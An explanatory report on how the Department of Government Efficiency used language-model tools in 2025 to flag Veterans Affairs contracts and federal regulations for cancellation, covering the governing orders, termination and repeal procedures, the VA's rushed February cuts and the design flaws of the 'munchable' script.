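# How DOGE Used AI to Flag Contracts and Regulations for Cancellation in 2025

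## What DOGE was ordered to do, and how contracts and rules are ended

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Donald Trump created on the day he returned to office, used artificial intelligence to list federal contracts and regulations to cancel. In March, Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. The VA runs hospitals and clinics for former service members, so a wrong label could end up affecting patients. Other DOGE staff, at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), developed SweetREX as part of a plan to cut half of all federal regulations. The tool marked sections of regulations for deletion and drafted the repeal documents. Both efforts drew attention because a model did the first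 reading for decisions that officials usually make with long knowledge of a program, and because the presidential orders behind them allowed only weeks for the work.

### DOGE and its teams

Despite its name, DOGE was never a department, which only Congress can create. Trump's order of January 20, the White House's *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), turned the United States Digital Service, a White House technology unit, into the United States DOGE Service, under an administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff. It also set up a temporary organization inside the service, with a closing date of July 4, 2026. The stated purpose was "modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity." The order contains no instruction to cancel a contract or repeal a rule. It refers several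 times to the president's "DOGE Agenda" but never defines it.

Each agency head had 30 days to form a DOGE team inside the agency, choosing at least four employees in consultation with the DOGE administrator. A team typically had a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. The team lead advised the agency head and coordinated with the central office. The order did not change the agency head's legal powers, so on paper a DOGE engineer at the VA could recommend a cancellation, but a VA official had to make it. Agency heads also had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

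It is harder to establish who gave the teams their orders. Trump described the businessman Elon Musk as DOGE's leader, but government lawyers told a court that Musk had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself", Scripps News reported. The White House then named Amy Gleason as acting administrator. She wrote in a sworn statement, quoted by The Independent, that Musk did not work at the DOGE Service and that neither of them reported to the other. The question was still in the courts a year later, when a New York judge forced the government in February 2026 to reveal the names of DOGE's employees and contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's DOJ Losing Court Fights Over DOGE, Musk Secrecy* (2026).

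Musk left in May 2025, but many of his recruits stayed on in the agencies, according to *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew*, a running list of DOGE staff by Asher-Schapiro, Bing and colleagues. DOGE shut down late that year, months before its official expiry, Williams (2026) reported in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*. At least 206 people had worked for it, according to *How many worked for DOGE?* (Newhouse, 2026). The count is a minimum because many agencies stonewalled the auditors.

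### The orders to cut

The instructions to cut came in separate orders over the following weeks. On January 31 Trump ordered each agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes or issues a new one, unless the law forbids it. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), covers memoranda and guidance documents as well as formal rules. It also requires the total cost of the year's new regulations, after counting repeals, to be "significantly less than zero." It does not mention waste or unlawful rules, and it refers to "unnecessary regulatory burdens" without defining them. Trump left the White House budget office to decide how to measure costs and what counts as one regulation. An agency could choose any ten rules whose combined cost offset that of the new one.

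Executive Order 14219, of February 19, gave agency heads 60 days, until April 20, to review all their regulations in coordination with their DOGE team leads and the budget office, and to submit a list of any that fell into seven classes. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring Lawful Governance* (2025), four of the classes concern legal authority. They cover rules that are unconstitutional or raise serious constitutional difficulties, rules that rest on an unlawful delegation of legislative power, rules that depart from "the best reading" of a statute, and rules on matters of social, political or economic significance that lack clear statutory authority. The other three cover rules that impose private costs not outweighed by public benefits, harm the national interest, or place undue burdens on small business.

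The order defines terms such as "agency head" and "enforcement action", but not "best reading", "significant costs" or "undue burdens", which a reviewer would have to apply. Lawyers can litigate the best reading of one statute for years. None of the seven classes covers a rule merely because no statute requires it. Congress often permits an agency to regulate without requiring it to, and a rule issued on that basis can be lawful.

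Trump followed this on April 9 with a memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*. He told agencies to prioritize rules that conflicted with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, and to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without asking for public comment where the law allowed it. Agencies had to send the White House a one-page explanation for every rule they had listed but decided to keep.

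The contract order, Executive Order 14222, was issued on February 26 and published in the Federal Register as *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025). It gave each agency head 30 days, until March 28, to review all existing contracts and grants that it covered and to "terminate or modify" them where appropriate and lawful. The aim was to reduce spending, or to redirect it to "promote efficiency and advance the policies of my Administration." The order does not define "waste, fraud, and abuse," a phrase it uses once, in a sentence that prioritizes the review of payments to educational institutions and foreign entities. It exempts direct assistance to individuals, law enforcement, the military, public safety and a few other areas, along with any "critical, acute, or emergency spending" that the agency head chooses to exempt. The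 exemptions do not name veterans' medical care, so it was up to the VA's leadership to decide whether a contract for hospital equipment counted as critical.

The Department of Homeland Security filled these gaps itself when it reviewed more than 17,000 contracts in March 2025 under the same order. *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the method. Each part of the department used written definitions to sort its contracts into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other", and then recommended what to do with them. The deputy secretary had to approve every termination. From January 20 through September, the department fully or partly terminated 438 contracts. DOGE and the government's central purchasing agency had sent the department their own lists of candidates for termination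 earlier in the year, but department officials traced only about 15 terminations to contracts on those lists.

### Ending a contract

Most federal contracts contain a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government stop the work when stopping is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. Private buyers rarely have this right. It grew out of the Civil War, when the government wanted to avoid paying for things it would no longer need once the fighting ended. Cancellation was not unusual before DOGE existed, and agencies reported terminating nearly 40,000 contracts in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *What Happens When a Government Contract is Terminated?* (2025).

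The contracting officer is the official with legal authority to sign, change and end an agency's contracts. Under *49.101 Authorities and responsibilities* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, that officer may terminate a contract "only when it is in the Government's interest." *49.102 Notice of termination* requires a written notice that states the clause authorizing the termination, the date it takes effect, how much of the work it covers and any special instructions. The contractor must then stop that work and end related subcontracts.

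After the government cancels a contract, the contractor generally has up to a year to submit a settlement proposal. If the two sides cannot agree, the contracting officer can set the amount. The government typically owes the costs the contractor has already incurred, a reasonable profit on work already done, the expense of settling subcontracts and disposing of inventory, and some legal and accounting fees. It does not normally owe the profit the contractor would have made on the rest of the work.

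The saving from a cancellation is the money the government would otherwise have spent, minus the settlement and whatever it then pays someone else if it still needs the work. Near the end of a contract, the saving can easily be zero or negative, which is presumably why, under the rulebook, officers should generally not terminate a contract with less than $5,000 of work remaining. Replacement costs can also offset a large saving. *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), GAO's audit of DOGE's published savings, describes a contract for modernizing financial management at a defense agency. Officials cut more than $28 million from the contract's value, then extended it by six months and gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to complete the same work.

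Courts seldom second-guess an agency's reasons for ending a contract. They have accepted that the agency no longer needed the goods, that costs had exceeded expectations, or that it preferred to have its own employees do the work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) quotes the federal appeals court for such disputes, which treats the contracting officer's decision as "conclusive" unless there is bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. Proving bad faith requires clear and convincing evidence, usually that officials meant to harm the contractor. A contract appeals board did find the government in breach after an agency took work away from a construction firm simply to get a better price. But a termination based on an honest mistake about what the contract was for would probably survive in court. The agency can correct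 the mistake by reinstating the contract, but only with the contractor's written consent, which a firm that has already let its staff go may be unable to give.

### Repealing a rule

A contracting officer can end a contract with a letter. Repealing a regulation takes much longer, because a regulation has the force of law and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 counts repeal as a form of rulemaking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), an agency must generally follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to adopt one. This applies even to a single section, or numbered provision, of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules.

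To repeal a rule, an agency normally starts by publishing a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that describes the repeal and the legal authority for it. Anyone may comment. The agency has to consider the comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule with its reasons. The final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, and the old rule stays in force until then. The agency also has to consider alternatives, such as repealing only part of the rule, and take account of people who have relied on it, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) stress in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*. Anyone who believes the agency skipped a step can take it to court.

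A direct final rule is a shortcut for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The agency publishes the finished rule with a future effective date and invites comments. If no adverse comment arrives, the rule takes effect on that date. If one does, the agency withdraws the rule and must start again with a proposal if it still wants the change. Because one serious objector can stop it, a direct final rule is poorly suited to contested repeals.

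An interim final rule binds people as soon as it is published, and the public comments afterwards. The agency typically promises to respond to the comments and issue a final version later, but often it never does. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis showing that agencies failed to replace 69 percent of interim final rules under President Barack Obama and 82 percent in Trump's first term.

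To skip the proposal stage, an agency usually needs "good cause", a finding that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Judges read this exception narrowly. They accept "unnecessary" when the agency has no choice about the outcome or the public has little interest in it, and the other grounds mostly when delay would endanger health or safety. Agencies do use the exception, but for few major rules, roughly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that, outside the pandemic, between two and ten major interim or direct final rules a year skipped the proposal stage from January 2013 to January 2025.

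Trump's April memorandum stretched the good-cause exception to cover rules that an agency itself had judged unlawful. Hart-Curran and Kranz doubt that this would hold up, because an agency that has changed its reading of a statute usually still has choices about how to respond, and they found that few agencies had tried it. Even a legally weak shortcut can work for a while, though. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency used an interim final rule to postpone compliance deadlines for steel plants, and opponents sued. The agency issued a final version in December, and in July 2026 the appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot. By then the delay had been in force for a year, and the court never decided whether the agency had good cause to skip public comment.

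### Language models and prompts

Both DOGE tools relied on a large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text. The user writes a prompt containing instructions and the material to judge. For a contract, the prompt might describe what makes a contract worth keeping, include the contract's text and ask for a label and a reason. Unless someone connects the model to other records, it works only from the prompt and general patterns from its training, so it has no way to check, for example, whether a hospital has staff who could take over a contractor's work. Every model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, and a programmer may set a lower limit to save time or money. If the description of the work is on page 20 and the program sends only the first five pages, the model will usually still return a label, with a reason that reads as if it were based on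 the whole document.

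## Contract cuts at Veterans Affairs before the AI script, January to mid-March 2025

Before Lavingia wrote any code for the VA, the department had announced a large round of contract cancellations, paused it, and started again with a shorter list. Lavingia began work on March 17, 2025, and wrote his program the next day, according to the investigative news organization ProPublica (2025), which later obtained the code. The first round of cuts began before Trump issued his contract order on February 26. That day, VA leaders were telling staff to halt terminations they had ordered two days earlier.

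### How officials chose the contracts

On February 4 the VA's chief of staff approved a statement for anyone who asked about DOGE, which said that the department had one DOGE employee, whose tasks included "identifying wasteful contracts". The next morning the director of a VA purchasing office, the Category Management Support Office, spoke with a DOGE team member, a senior adviser to the secretary and the interim head of acquisition. The director then asked colleagues to load "just over 2000" professional services contracts into a system called ADDS UP to "build the analytics and processes needed for the DOGE review." A colleague who had sorted active contracts by type found only 1,834 and asked how the office was defining professional services. The exchange is among the emails that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released under the Freedom of Information Act.

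DOGE also asked for individual contracts by number. On the same day, it requested two with the news company Politico. One was a subscription to coverage of veterans' health policy that had cost $32,250 in its first year.

Other agencies faced similar pressure. In early February, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, asked them all to review "non-essential consulting" contracts, according to Federal News Network's *These are the agencies spending the most on consulting contracts* (2025).

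Talking Points Memo's *More On the Vets Contract Purge At the VA* gives the most specific account of how the VA got from about 2,000 contracts to a list of cancellations, based on unnamed sources. Contracting officers give each federal contract an industry code that describes its main purpose. DOGE staff came across code 541611, for administrative and general management consulting, and assumed that the VA could do without the contracts filed under it. A VA official then sent contracting officers a spreadsheet of all 800 to 1,000 of those contracts.

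An internal email supports the outline of this story. A VA contracting official wrote on February 25 that DOGE had targeted contracts broadly categorized as "consulting", and that ending some of them would halt chemotherapy and imaging services, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025). A contractor quoted in Talking Points Memo's *You Must Read This* believed that DOGE had canceled every professional services contract, but a narrower filter, such as the industry code, fits the numbers better. The VA later said it had reviewed nearly 2,000 professional services contracts, and the leaked list contained 875. POGO's *VA's DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency* attributes the cuts to keyword searches, but it makes that claim about DOGE in general and gives no example of a search at the VA.

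Nobody in these accounts mentions AI. The emails about ADDS UP come closest because they use the word "analytics", which could include AI, but they describe importing contract files and looking them up by number. Filtering one column of a spreadsheet could have produced the February list.

### Eleven hours and 255 characters

According to Talking Points Memo, the spreadsheet went out on the morning of Friday, February 21, and contracting officers had until the end of the business day to object. The VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later described what appears to be the same order. According to a summary of the findings in Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), officials received 1,049 contract actions that day and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval from deputy under secretaries and report back. They had to get through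 about 95 actions an hour. A contract action is a single order or change under a contract, so the number of contracts may have been smaller.

Some offices did not finish reviewing their contracts. The director of the Category Management Support Office told the inspector general that VA senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to proceed anyway. In effect, they treated unreviewed contracts the same as those that reviewers had judged dispensable. The offices with the most contracts to defend were presumably the most likely to run out of time.

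The VA had a better method, a questionnaire it had built to ask whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, required specialized skills that the VA could not hire for, or was only administrative support, such as scheduling. Only someone who knows the hospital can answer these questions. An official in Washington, for example, cannot tell from a contract's title whether a rural clinic could recruit its own radiation safety officer. The inspector general found that the deadlines left too little time to use the questionnaire properly.

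Staff who wanted to save a contract also had little space to argue for it. ProPublica obtained an internal email, written before Lavingia's analysis, warning an employee that a contract was on a list for possible termination. Anyone who objected had to send a justification up the chain of command. On previous requests, the justification had been limited to one sentence of "no more than 255 characters", which had to explain why the contract was essential to the legal purposes of the Veterans Health Administration, the part of the VA that runs its hospitals and clinics. ProPublica compared the limit to the 280 characters on Musk's social media platform, X, though it may have come from software, since 255 is a common maximum for a database text field.

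In 255 characters, or about 40 words, an employee could state that the law requires annual inspections of a hospital's CT scanner and that nobody on staff can do them. That left no room to cite the regulation, describe what happened the last time an inspection lapsed, or compare the contractor's price with the cost of hiring. A reader who did not know the hospital would have to trust the claim or ignore it. The format also made it hard to tell a weak contract from a strong one, because an employee could write a confident sentence about either.

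The deadline seems to have varied. One employee told ProPublica they had just a few hours to justify keeping a service. In a March 7 letter published by the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley (2025), fourteen House Democrats asked Collins why employees had to justify contracts in a single sentence and within one hour of learning that the contracts might be terminated. The members gave no source for the one-hour deadline, but they described the one-sentence rule three months before ProPublica published the email.

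Between February and June, senior advisers and the VA's acquisition office issued at least 47 orders telling contracting officials to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts. DOGE and the General Services Administration also sent follow-up emails. Officials told the inspector general that the lists came in inconsistent formats and sometimes included the same contract action twice. The VA had no database for tracking the changes until April.

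Even so, the contracting officers generally followed the rules for terminating contracts (Heckman 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). The federal purchasing rules deal mainly with authority, notice and settlement, so an officer can comply with all of them while ending a contract that a hospital needs.

### From 875 contracts to 585

On Monday, February 24, VA leaders told employees to begin terminating hundreds of contracts, and some stop-work orders went out that evening, according to ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* (2025). On Tuesday, Collins announced savings of about $2 billion in a video on X. He said the contracts had paid for things like "PowerPoint slides and meeting minutes" and for coaching and training. Federal Times observed that he appeared to be holding the list of contracts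 as he spoke, but the VA refused to release it. If the figure was right, the savings were about 0.5 percent of the department's annual budget.

Employees leaked the list almost at once. Davies and Natanson, in *DOGE to cancel government contracts that help veterans, records show*, reported that same Tuesday on an internal spreadsheet of 875 contracts. Some covered the safe disposal of chemical waste, environmental testing to meet hospital safety standards, and help for clinical leaders setting up new cancer treatment systems. The Associated Press saw a partial list that included calibration of radiation detection equipment and support for more than 24,000 requests for records of veterans' service and toxic exposure. ABC News found contracts for legally required annual inspections of CT scanners, MRI machines and dental X-ray units, which VA staff may not use without them. One contractor said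 the VA hired outside inspectors because it could not afford to do the work in-house.

It is harder to say how typical these contracts were. Blumenthal, Takano and other lawmakers wrote to Collins in May that the list was mostly "direct services for veterans or supporting VA operations", in a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025). But "supporting VA operations" could include leadership coaching. Their stronger point was that more than a dozen of the contracts helped the VA to detect waste, fraud and abuse, or to carry out auditors' recommendations. Officials trying to cut waste would presumably have kept those if they had checked what the contracts were for.

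By Wednesday afternoon VA leaders had changed course. They emailed agency heads to "halt any contract terminations that are in progress" and promised further reviews before "a new final decision", a phrase quoted in The Hill's *VA reverses course, halts contract cancellations after pressure from Congress*. A VA spokesperson told The Hill that the department had made no final decisions, although contractors had received stop-work orders on Monday evening. By Wednesday the VA had rescinded some of those orders, but not all.

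The VA terminated contracts with at least six small companies, all owned by disabled veterans, that were helping to introduce its new electronic health record. It then began reversing some of the terminations, but many of the affected companies had already laid off staff, according to Federal News Network's *VA cuts support work for new EHR after canceling hundreds of contracts* (2025).

On March 3, the VA announced that it would cancel 585 contracts worth about $1.8 billion. The government had already spent roughly half of that, which left about $900 million to redirect to health care and benefits. In a week, the list had shrunk by a third, from 875 contracts, but its stated value had fallen by only a tenth. If all 585 were on the original list, the contracts the VA spared averaged about $700,000 each, and those it still planned to cancel averaged about $3 million. These averages are rough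 because both total values are rounded, and the VA's contract values later turned out to be unreliable. Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, reported that the department initially valued the contracts it ended during DOGE's cost-cutting at $120.9 billion.

### The review the VA described

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) press release *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) described the process as "a deliberative, multi-level review" of nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. The VA said career employees had rated each contract by how closely it supported veterans, and senior leaders and contracting officials had also taken part. The employees responsible for a contract could stop its cancellation if they thought canceling it would harm care, benefits or services. The VA said it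 had kept contracts that directly supported veterans or provided something it could not do itself, such as third-party certification, and had typically canceled those for work its own staff could do. It also said it had found several contracts for identical services and kept enough of them to maintain continuity.

Specialists probably did influence the cuts in the week after the pause, when staff objected and the list shrank from 875 contracts to 585. Four employees told NBC News that the first list showed little sign that anyone at DOGE had analyzed what the contracts did, and that regional health care staff had then argued for many of them to be reinstated. NBC News' *DOGE plans to cut VA contracts may harm veterans' care, employees say* (2025) attributes the drop to these objections. Collins himself later told Congress that the VA had "rapidly reversed and restored" services, including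 radiation safety and suicide prevention, after hearing from its specialists, so in those cases they influenced the outcome only after the VA had ordered the cancellations.

NBC News also reviewed documents identifying 200 of the contracts that remained on the list. They included contracts for certifying the areas where hospital pharmacies mix drugs, testing air quality to prevent infections, and accrediting stroke centers. This seems to conflict with the VA's promise to spare third-party certification. After the story appeared, the VA said it had never planned to cancel several of the services, including pharmacy sterility certification and safety monitoring of hospital radiation equipment. It had declined to comment on specific contracts without their names and numbers, which NBC News withheld to protect its sources. Outsiders could not check the pharmacy claim because the VA had not published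 the list. The claim about radiation equipment is doubtful because ABC News had reported a week earlier on inspection contracts that the VA canceled and then restored, and Collins's letter to Congress lists radiation safety among the restored services.

On Thursday, March 6, the department told its regional contracting offices that there would be no "more opportunities to stop termination" of listed contracts. It added, "We understand the potential ramifications." Three days earlier, the VA had publicly said that career staff could block cancellations, and they now lost whatever power they had to do so. The VA had also suspended several employees whom it accused of sharing information about the terminations, according to a VA official and a congressional staffer. The leaks probably contributed to the pause, since Congress had learned from them what the contracts were for.

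Some reversals came later still. POGO found a suicide prevention contract that the VA canceled in early March and marked "Un-Terminate" a week afterward.

The VA announced the 585 cancellations two weeks before Lavingia started work, so his script cannot have selected them. For other contracts, the termination date alone does not show who or what selected them. VA staff told Congress that a cancellation remained "pre-decisional" until the contracting officer had signed the termination letter and negotiated any settlement, so a contract that officials picked in February could have been officially terminated in April. Attributing a spring cancellation to the script therefore requires checking that the contract was not on one of the earlier lists. Lawmakers were still asking the VA for those lists in late May.

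Contract cuts at Veterans Affairs were already rushed and thinly justified before the AI script. The February list seems to have come from a category label, and the staff who knew the contracts had only hours to object and a single sentence to do it in. Lavingia's script should be judged against that process, since it at least used the first pages of each contract.

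## How the March 2025 script sorted Veterans Affairs contracts

Sahil Lavingia reported to VA headquarters at 7:45 a.m. on March 17, 2025, eleven days before agencies had to finish reviewing their contracts. He recalled in *The Trump-Musk Fallout + A DOGE Coder Speaks + ChefGPT* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, that the time and place were all he knew about the job. He learned who his boss was on about the third day, by which time he had finished the first version of the munchable script.

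### A new programmer at the VA

Lavingia had worked for nearly 15 years as a software engineer and entrepreneur, but he had no formal training in AI and no experience in health care or government, according to ProPublica. He was an early employee of Pinterest and then founded Gumroad, which helps people sell their creative work online. When Gumroad almost collapsed in 2015, he laid off three quarters of the staff and, as he later wrote on his blog, kept the company going by "replacing every manual process with an automated one." Around the same time, he applied to DOGE's predecessor, the US Digital Service, and never heard back.

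His title at the VA was senior adviser to the chief of staff, according to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025). He hoped to speed up disability claims, but his DOGE colleagues talked mainly about cutting costs. As part of his work, he sat in on contract meetings and asked why things were so expensive. He told Hard Fork that he often went in suspicious of a contract, such as a $40 million contract for processing claims, and left thinking, "oh, I get it." People who knew the contracts could answer his questions in those meetings, but the script had no step for consulting them.

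Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review the VA's contracts by hand in the time the president had allowed. He put the number of contracts at 90,000, while the VA says it has 76,000. Even at one minute each, 76,000 contracts would take one person about 32 forty-hour weeks. He thought code could not really meet the deadline either, but he wrote some anyway with help from AI. He spent the rest of his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them.

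Lavingia's government laptop would not run Python, a common programming language, or Git, which programmers use to track changes to their code. The published lines of the script look like Python, so he evidently found a way around the restriction. He also had no earlier DOGE tool to build on. "It seemed like every engineer started from scratch," he wrote on his blog, as quoted in *Founder Sahil Lavingia says he was booted from DOGE* (Bort, 2025).

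### From contract to ranked list

A source gave ProPublica reporter Vernal Coleman a memo on automating the selection of wasteful contracts. ProPublica later got the code on an SD card, along with results from early runs, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* includes long excerpts from the prompts, with comments from experts.

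The program handled one document at a time. It discarded everything after the first 10,000 characters "to stay within token limits," according to a comment in the code. A token is a unit of text that language models process, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The program then sent the text it had kept to the model twice, first to extract basic facts and then to get a verdict.

ProPublica equated 10,000 characters with about 2,500 words, which would allow only four characters per word, including the space after it. English prose averages about six, and official prose tends to run higher. One of the reasons the model gave for flagging an internet contract, for example, has 35 words and 241 characters, or almost seven per word. At six or seven characters per word, the program kept 1,400 to 1,700 words, or about three single-spaced pages. The figure of 2,500 is probably a count of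 tokens, which are about four characters long in English text. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text, which also fits a count of tokens, because several of the company's models at the time accepted 128,000 tokens, or 51 times 2,500. If 2,500 is a token count, the model received about a third less of each contract than ProPublica reported.

Lavingia blamed his tools. He said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. ProPublica does not name the version, so it is unclear whether the model required such a low text limit or Lavingia chose a cautious one. He could also have sent each contract in parts, although that would have taken longer. The opening pages of a federal contract contain little more than summary information, so the model often had to judge a service without an adequate description of the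 contractor's work.

The first request was for ten details. The model had to find the contract's number, the number of any parent contract, the vendor, the contracting officer, the total value, the value for fiscal year 2025 and the remaining obligations. It also had to write a description and determine whether the document was a modification (a change to an existing contract) or an "IDIQ" (indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity) contract, which lets an agency order goods or services as needed. If the model could not find a detail, it was supposed to write "Not found."

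Lavingia asked the model to describe each contract by identifying the vendor, the service and the people who benefited. His example replaced "Custom powered wheelchair" with an explanation that a company supplied wheelchairs and maintenance to patients at VA medical centers. This was sensible, since a full sentence is more useful to a reviewer than a title.

Lavingia had less reason to ask the model for dollar amounts, because USAspending, the government's public spending database, already had accurate figures. The model sometimes picked the wrong number from the page. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury Department under President Obama, told ProPublica that relying on the model for these figures was "the lazy approach." Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

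The program sent both requests with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions meant to shape all of a model's answers. Most of Lavingia's system prompt was about which contracts to cancel, so the model received instructions about diversity programs and consulting even when its only task was to find a vendor's name and a few numbers. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model, and that adding more instructions to fix a problem can make the problem worse.

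The second request was for the label. In the published excerpt, the program inserted the same 10,000 characters again, not the details from the first pass, so those details would not have affected the label, whether they were right or wrong. The model could label a contract munchable or not munchable, or mark it "N/A" if it was a modification. Lavingia provided no label for contracts that the model had too little information to judge. In one case, the model answered "Not found" for every detail in the first pass but labeled the contract munchable, partly because it found no evidence of medical care.

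Lavingia then gave the results to VA employees. "I basically put munchable at the top and then the others below," he told ProPublica. Because the list had only these two ranks, a contract flagged because it clearly paid for presentation slides and one flagged because its opening pages did not explain its purpose would both have gone to the top. A reviewer would have had to compare the model's reasons or open the contracts to tell which label was less reliable. Lavingia said that officials terminated nothing "without human review," and that he would never recommend running his code and just following its output.

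### The criteria

The second prompt sorted contracts mainly by how far removed they were from patient care. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse. Level 1 was "necessary consultants that can't be insourced," meaning consultants whose work VA employees could not take over. Lavingia told the model to spare both levels. Level 2 and above covered anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care," which the prompt classified as "munchable."

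He defined direct patient care in more detail than anything else. It included physical examinations, medication, medical procedures and monitoring how patients respond. He also told the model to spare contracts that supplied drugs, medical equipment or custom devices such as prosthetics, and those that maintained "critical" medical equipment. But the model had to decide which equipment was critical. It also had to decide which therapies were "essential" and had "proven efficacy," which can be hard even for a specialist with the research at hand. Another line told it to distinguish medical support from psychosocial support without specifying which kind to keep, so it could have either spared or flagged a counseling contract. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, pointed out this omission to ProPublica.

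Lavingia never defined a layer or explained how to count them. A company that sterilizes surgical instruments, for example, has no obvious place in the scheme. Surgeons cannot operate without its work, but its employees may never see a patient, and Level 1 protects only consultants. Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica journalists who analyzed the prompt, told GIJN that it had a "baked-in assumption" that anyone who was not like a bedside nurse was not directly involved in patient care.

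Work that VA employees could easily do was also munchable. Lavingia gave ten examples, including video production, call centers, presentations, event planning, basic computer support and non-specialized training. The examples clarify the category but do not help the model decide whether a particular hospital has anyone free to do the work. Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies governments' use of AI, told ProPublica that making this judgment takes a sophisticated understanding of medicine, management and staffing. He added that services like those on the list are often cheaper to buy from a contractor, and that moving them in-house could draw staff away from patients. Lavingia conceded part of this, saying he did not want cuts that would force the VA to hire many people, which it could not do anyway because of a hiring freeze.

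The most prominent criteria in the results were a contract's distance from patient care and whether employees could do the work in-house. The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that employees could do the work, and nearly every reason it gave contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care." These stated reasons don't prove how the model arrived at its labels, but they match the prompt's emphasis.

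The term "soft services" covered a list of 23 munchable items. Some are broad, such as "consulting & research services," and one, "non-performing/non-essential contracts," restates the question the model was supposed to answer. Others are so specific that they may have come from individual contracts, such as "Data Commons Software as a Service." The list includes support for the PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded care and benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. It also includes "casefinding" and "case abstracts," cancer registry terms for identifying patients and summarizing their records. Lavingia did not tell the model which services the law requires, so it had no instruction to treat them differently from services such as coaching.

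Some items on the list contradict the rest of the prompt. Lavingia marked healthcare technology management as munchable. In hospitals, that usually means looking after medical equipment, yet elsewhere he told the model to spare maintenance of critical equipment. He also marked recruiting and staffing under IDIQ contracts as munchable, even though a staffing company may supply the bedside nurses that Level 0 was meant to protect. The prompt did not explain which instruction took priority.

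Lavingia wrote a list of 17 "important exceptions," including financial audits, accreditation reviews, fraud investigations, nursing home inspections, and safety checks on CT and MRI scanners. The VA had been embarrassed in February by its attempts to cancel many of these kinds of contracts, so the exceptions may well reflect that experience. They worked only partly, as the model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts as soft services, including one for work that its output described as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing."

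The instructions mention diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs three times, always as munchable, but never define them. The model flagged very few contracts for this reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract were unlikely to mention such programs. The blog post *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary* describes Lavingia's work as scanning contracts for any mention of DEI, which does not fit these results. Lavingia himself called his program "a contract analysis script using LLMs to flag wasteful spending." The blog post may have confused it with another of his tools, described by Bort, that searched internal documents for terms related to DEI, gender identity, climate and Covid policies.

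The model was supposed to consider price only for maintenance contracts, flagging those whose cost seemed excessive as possibly overpriced "despite being necessary." It had no comparable prices and usually lacked a full description of the work. Jaquith said that judging whether a price is reasonable is hard even for a person, and that he did not see how a model could do it without specialized training. It is also unclear how the flag affected the final label, since a necessary but overpriced contract should be renegotiated rather than canceled.

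### Corrections that added cancellations

The prompt has a section headed "Important clarifications based on past analysis errors," which contains three items, numbered 2, 3 and 4. Item 2 classifies managing the "lifecycle" of drugs, as distinct from supplying them, as munchable. Item 3 does the same for backup administrative roles, such as alternates for the officials who monitor contractors' work, on the grounds that they duplicate effort. Item 4 adds contract extensions for renovation and modernization, unless they are directly tied to patient care. All three also appear in the list of soft services.

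Lavingia told ProPublica that the items probably came from a session in which he ran an earlier version of the script and someone from DOGE, whom he did not identify, complained, "It's not being aggressive enough." He did not know why the numbering starts at 2, but guessed that he had disagreed with the first item and left it out. If so, he had some power to resist such requests.

ProPublica found that all the clarifications about past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not contracts it should have spared. This is true of the items under that heading, but other parts of the prompt may also be corrections. The 17 exceptions all protect contracts, and Lavingia or someone else could have added them after seeing bad results.

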